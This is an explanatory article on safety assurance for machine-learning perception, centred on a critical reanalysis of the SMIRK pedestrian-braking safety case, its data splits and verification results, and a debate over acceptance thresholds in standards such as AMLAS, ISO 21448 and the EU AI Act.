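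Under Article 9, developers must test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds that they defined in advance. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the EU must take it into account when it writes new rules for them.

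| Guidance | Over-training | Ensemble diversity | Test required | Threshold | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) | Named as a typical error | Multiple classifiers given as an example | No particular test for overfitting | None | Independent data recommended |
| Centre for Assuring Autonomy, York | Named | Named; developers should not assume independence | Comparison of training and test performance | "Significant" deterioration, without a figure | Independent team recommended |
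| AMLAS | Addressed by separating the data | No stage of its own | Internal test and verification | Set by the developer | Verification on data kept out of training |
| Medical principles (2021) | Named as a known risk | Not named | Yes, under clinically relevant conditions | None | Not specified, but test data must be independent |
| EU AI Act | Named in a definition | Redundancy allowed, diversity not required | Yes | Set by the developer in advance | The developer, with an outside body for some products |

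### The SMIRK safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) present what they believe is the first complete application of AMLAS by people other than its authors. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, on rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. The researchers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

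The system makes its decision in four steps.

1. Radar detects an object and calculates whether the car will hit it within four seconds.
2. A neural network, YOLOv5s, checks the camera image for a pedestrian.
3. A "safety cage" checks whether the detected object resembles the training data and whether its position is physically plausible.
4. If all these checks agree, the car brakes as hard as it can.

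The safety cage is meant to prevent ghost braking, which is braking for something that is not a pedestrian. Its main part is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unlike the autoencoder's training images. The cage relies on this second learned model, so it is not a guard in the strict sense. The autoencoder also trained on the same data as the detector.

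#### How the team divided the data

The simulator had eight pedestrian figures. Each walked the same 616 paths, which varied in speed, angle and distance. The team also recorded five geometric shapes crossing the road to represent objects that should not trigger braking. They put all recordings of a given figure or shape into just one of the three data sets.

| Data set | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
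| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

The developers used about 80% of the development data for training and the rest for validation, and kept frames from the same video sequence in the same set so that near-duplicates would not appear in both. A detector cannot do well on the verification data just by memorising the three figures it trained on.

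All eight figures walked the same paths on the same kind of road in the same weather, so the verification data test SMIRK on new people but not on new scenes. The verification set has 208,884 images but only three pedestrians. A margin of error based on the number of images would be tiny, but it would not indicate how well SMIRK recognises other pedestrians.

#### What the team did against overfitting

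The team trained the detector for ten passes through the training data. About 2% of the development images contained no pedestrian, to teach the detector what to ignore. The team compared candidate models on a single accuracy measure because assessors could understand it more easily than the detector's more complicated default. They then used 27,843 validation images to choose the confidence score above which the detector reports a pedestrian.

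Borg and colleagues report results for the internal test and verification data but not for the training images, so readers cannot calculate the generalisation gap. Within 80 metres, the detector on its own missed 0.17% of the pedestrians in the internal test and 0.14% in the verification data, so it detected new pedestrian figures about as well as those in the internal test.

The false detection rate generalized less well to the internal test. The team had chosen the confidence score to allow at most one false detection per 1,000 images in the development data. In the internal test, which included shapes new to the detector, it made 4.2 per 1,000. It had probably learned to ignore cylinders but not cones. Training for more or fewer passes might not have changed this, because the development data contained only one kind of object to ignore.

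#### What the verification found

Engineers from Infotiv led the verification. Their company had no part in developing the model, but they belonged to the same research project as the developers. They concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements with the safety cage switched on.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
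| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues state the last limit inconsistently. Their written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but their results table uses 3%. SMIRK with the safety cage meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

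The cage removed 307 false detections within 80 metres but also rejected 2,762 correctly detected pedestrians, or about nine for each false detection removed. The ratio would differ on a real road, because 97% of the verification images contained a pedestrian and a car on a real road would pass many more harmless objects. Even so, the cage made misses within 50 metres almost 18 times as frequent.

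This had not shown up in the internal test, where the cage added only 20 misses. The results for each figure in the verification data show where the extra misses came from.

| Pedestrian | Missed by detector alone | Missed with safety cage | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |

When SMIRK missed the child, the child was usually more than 80 metres away, outside the range in which SMIRK has to work. The construction worker is a more serious problem, because all the misses added by the cage were within 50 metres and 92% of them were of the worker. Each figure walked the same paths, so about 31,000 of the images within 50 metres should show the worker. The cage therefore made SMIRK miss him in about 8% of these images, above the 7% limit. The team had also required SMIRK to recognise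 pedestrians regardless of their appearance.

The detector generalised to the worker almost perfectly, but the autoencoder meant to make it safer did not, probably because it had trained on three people in ordinary clothes and treated the worker's clothes as an anomaly. The team had chosen the autoencoder's rejection threshold on validation images of the same three people, so neither training nor tuning exposed it to anyone new.

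Borg and colleagues checked the child separately because they considered it the "most troublesome" part of the data, and found that SMIRK missed only 0.81% of images within 50 metres. They report no such check for the construction worker. Readers can still find the problem in the published tables, which is a strong argument for publishing errors by subset.

#### Tests of the whole system

The team then ran 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with geometric shapes. They chose these from 2,754 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car, occurred at least once. They repeated each scenario, randomly changing its numerical values by up to 10%.

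SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 original pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car, and in one SMIRK barely slowed before impact. SMIRK never braked for a shape, and it also passed the repeated scenarios.

These results are encouraging, because a system can miss a pedestrian in some frames and still brake in time. But only four of the original scenarios involved the construction worker, which makes eight with the repetitions. If SMIRK failed to brake for him in 8% of scenarios, it would still pass all eight about half the time. Even if all 50 pedestrian runs had no braking failure, they would only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 6%, and only if they were a random sample of the situations the car will meet.

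#### Remaining doubts

AMLAS requires developers to keep a log of erroneous behaviour. The SMIRK team recorded that its detector was weak at detecting distant children and pedestrians only partly in view. SMIRK missed 22% of the partly visible pedestrians with the cage and 16% without it. The team also recorded that the cage is unreliable at close range, so they disabled its anomaly check for objects less than 10 metres away.

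The simulator raises further doubts. It contains only what somebody has added, so the detector has never had to ignore a letterbox or a deer. Borg and colleagues say it is an open question how to specify such negative examples for simulated data. They also gave all pedestrians one radar signature and all shapes a simpler one, and they acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

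They nevertheless conclude that the evidence is sufficient for SMIRK's narrow operating conditions. Under the Adelard templates, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the construction worker is a defeater, a specific doubt that undermines this claim unless the developers can answer it. They might answer it by adding more kinds of clothing to the autoencoder's training data and then verifying SMIRK on previously unused figures.

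### More recent cases

Researchers have since applied similar methods to other systems. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) builds on an earlier safety argument for object detection in automated valet parking. It aims to attach confidence values to parts of that argument and link them to evidence about the model and its surroundings. An assessor could then see which claims are weakly supported, but the values are only as reliable as the evidence behind them. For example, an average over all pedestrians would have given high confidence in SMIRK.

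*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) extends the approach to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and language into driving actions. It lists current methods, including AMLAS and AMLAS-r, one of several extensions that focus on reliability.

The only ensemble examples in York's guidance are the small experiments with a golf cart and a radio-controlled car. Bloomfield and colleagues note that assessing the cart's two distance sensors would require a detailed analysis of how their failures are correlated, but they do not provide one. Developers therefore still lack a worked example of how to argue from measured joint failures to a safety claim.

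### Paperwork or evidence?

Critics object that developers can follow such guidance without producing much evidence. *The Safety of Autonomy* describes UL's standard and similar ones as generally "goal setting", and says that frameworks such as the Safety Critical Systems Club's generally lack objective criteria for judging compliance. Under COM3-2, for instance, a developer could write that early stopping protects against overfitting without showing that it improved the model.

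SMIRK partly supports this objection. AMLAS prescribes 34 documents and other items of evidence, and Borg and colleagues found that the safety case was large even for a system with such narrow operating conditions. This work did not prevent an inconsistent limit or reveal the problem with the construction worker. The paperwork may become easier to produce, since researchers have begun using language models to generate safety cases. Some also use them to look for defeaters, which could be more valuable if it uncovers mistakes like these.

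The usual reply is that a general standard cannot set one threshold for every use. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains that ISO 21448 makes developers define a numerical acceptance criterion for each safety goal. In his notation, $A(i)$ means that input $i$ satisfies the assumptions about where the system operates, $G(i)$ means that the system behaves acceptably on it, and $P(i)$ is the probability of meeting it in service. The system is acceptably safe if

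$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,A(i)\,\wedge\,G(i)} P(i)}{\sum_{i:\,A(i)} P(i)} \ge AC$$

The left side is the probability of acceptable behaviour when the assumptions hold, and $AC$ is the lowest value that developers may accept. $AC$ depends on what happens after a failure. SMIRK's developers judged that a driver could usually brake for a pedestrian the system had missed but could do nothing about ghost braking. This helps to justify a cage that allows more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. The same 7% limit on misses would be much harder to defend in a car without a driver.

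A test can miss the situations in which failures concentrate, because developers never know $P(i)$ exactly and failures are not spread evenly over the inputs. Burton therefore wants evidence besides a passed test, about the model's weaknesses and about how well other components catch its errors. He expects that for many applications, developers can make a convincing argument only if they restrict what the system has to do.

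His reply justifies letting developers choose the threshold, but not carelessly choosing it. Borg and colleagues took their 93% requirement from an example in AMLAS, then checked that SMIRK could meet it. This shows the figure was achievable, but not that missing the other 7% would be safe. A standard could leave the number open and still require developers to derive it from the hazard, set it before testing and apply it separately to each group of people the system has to recognise.
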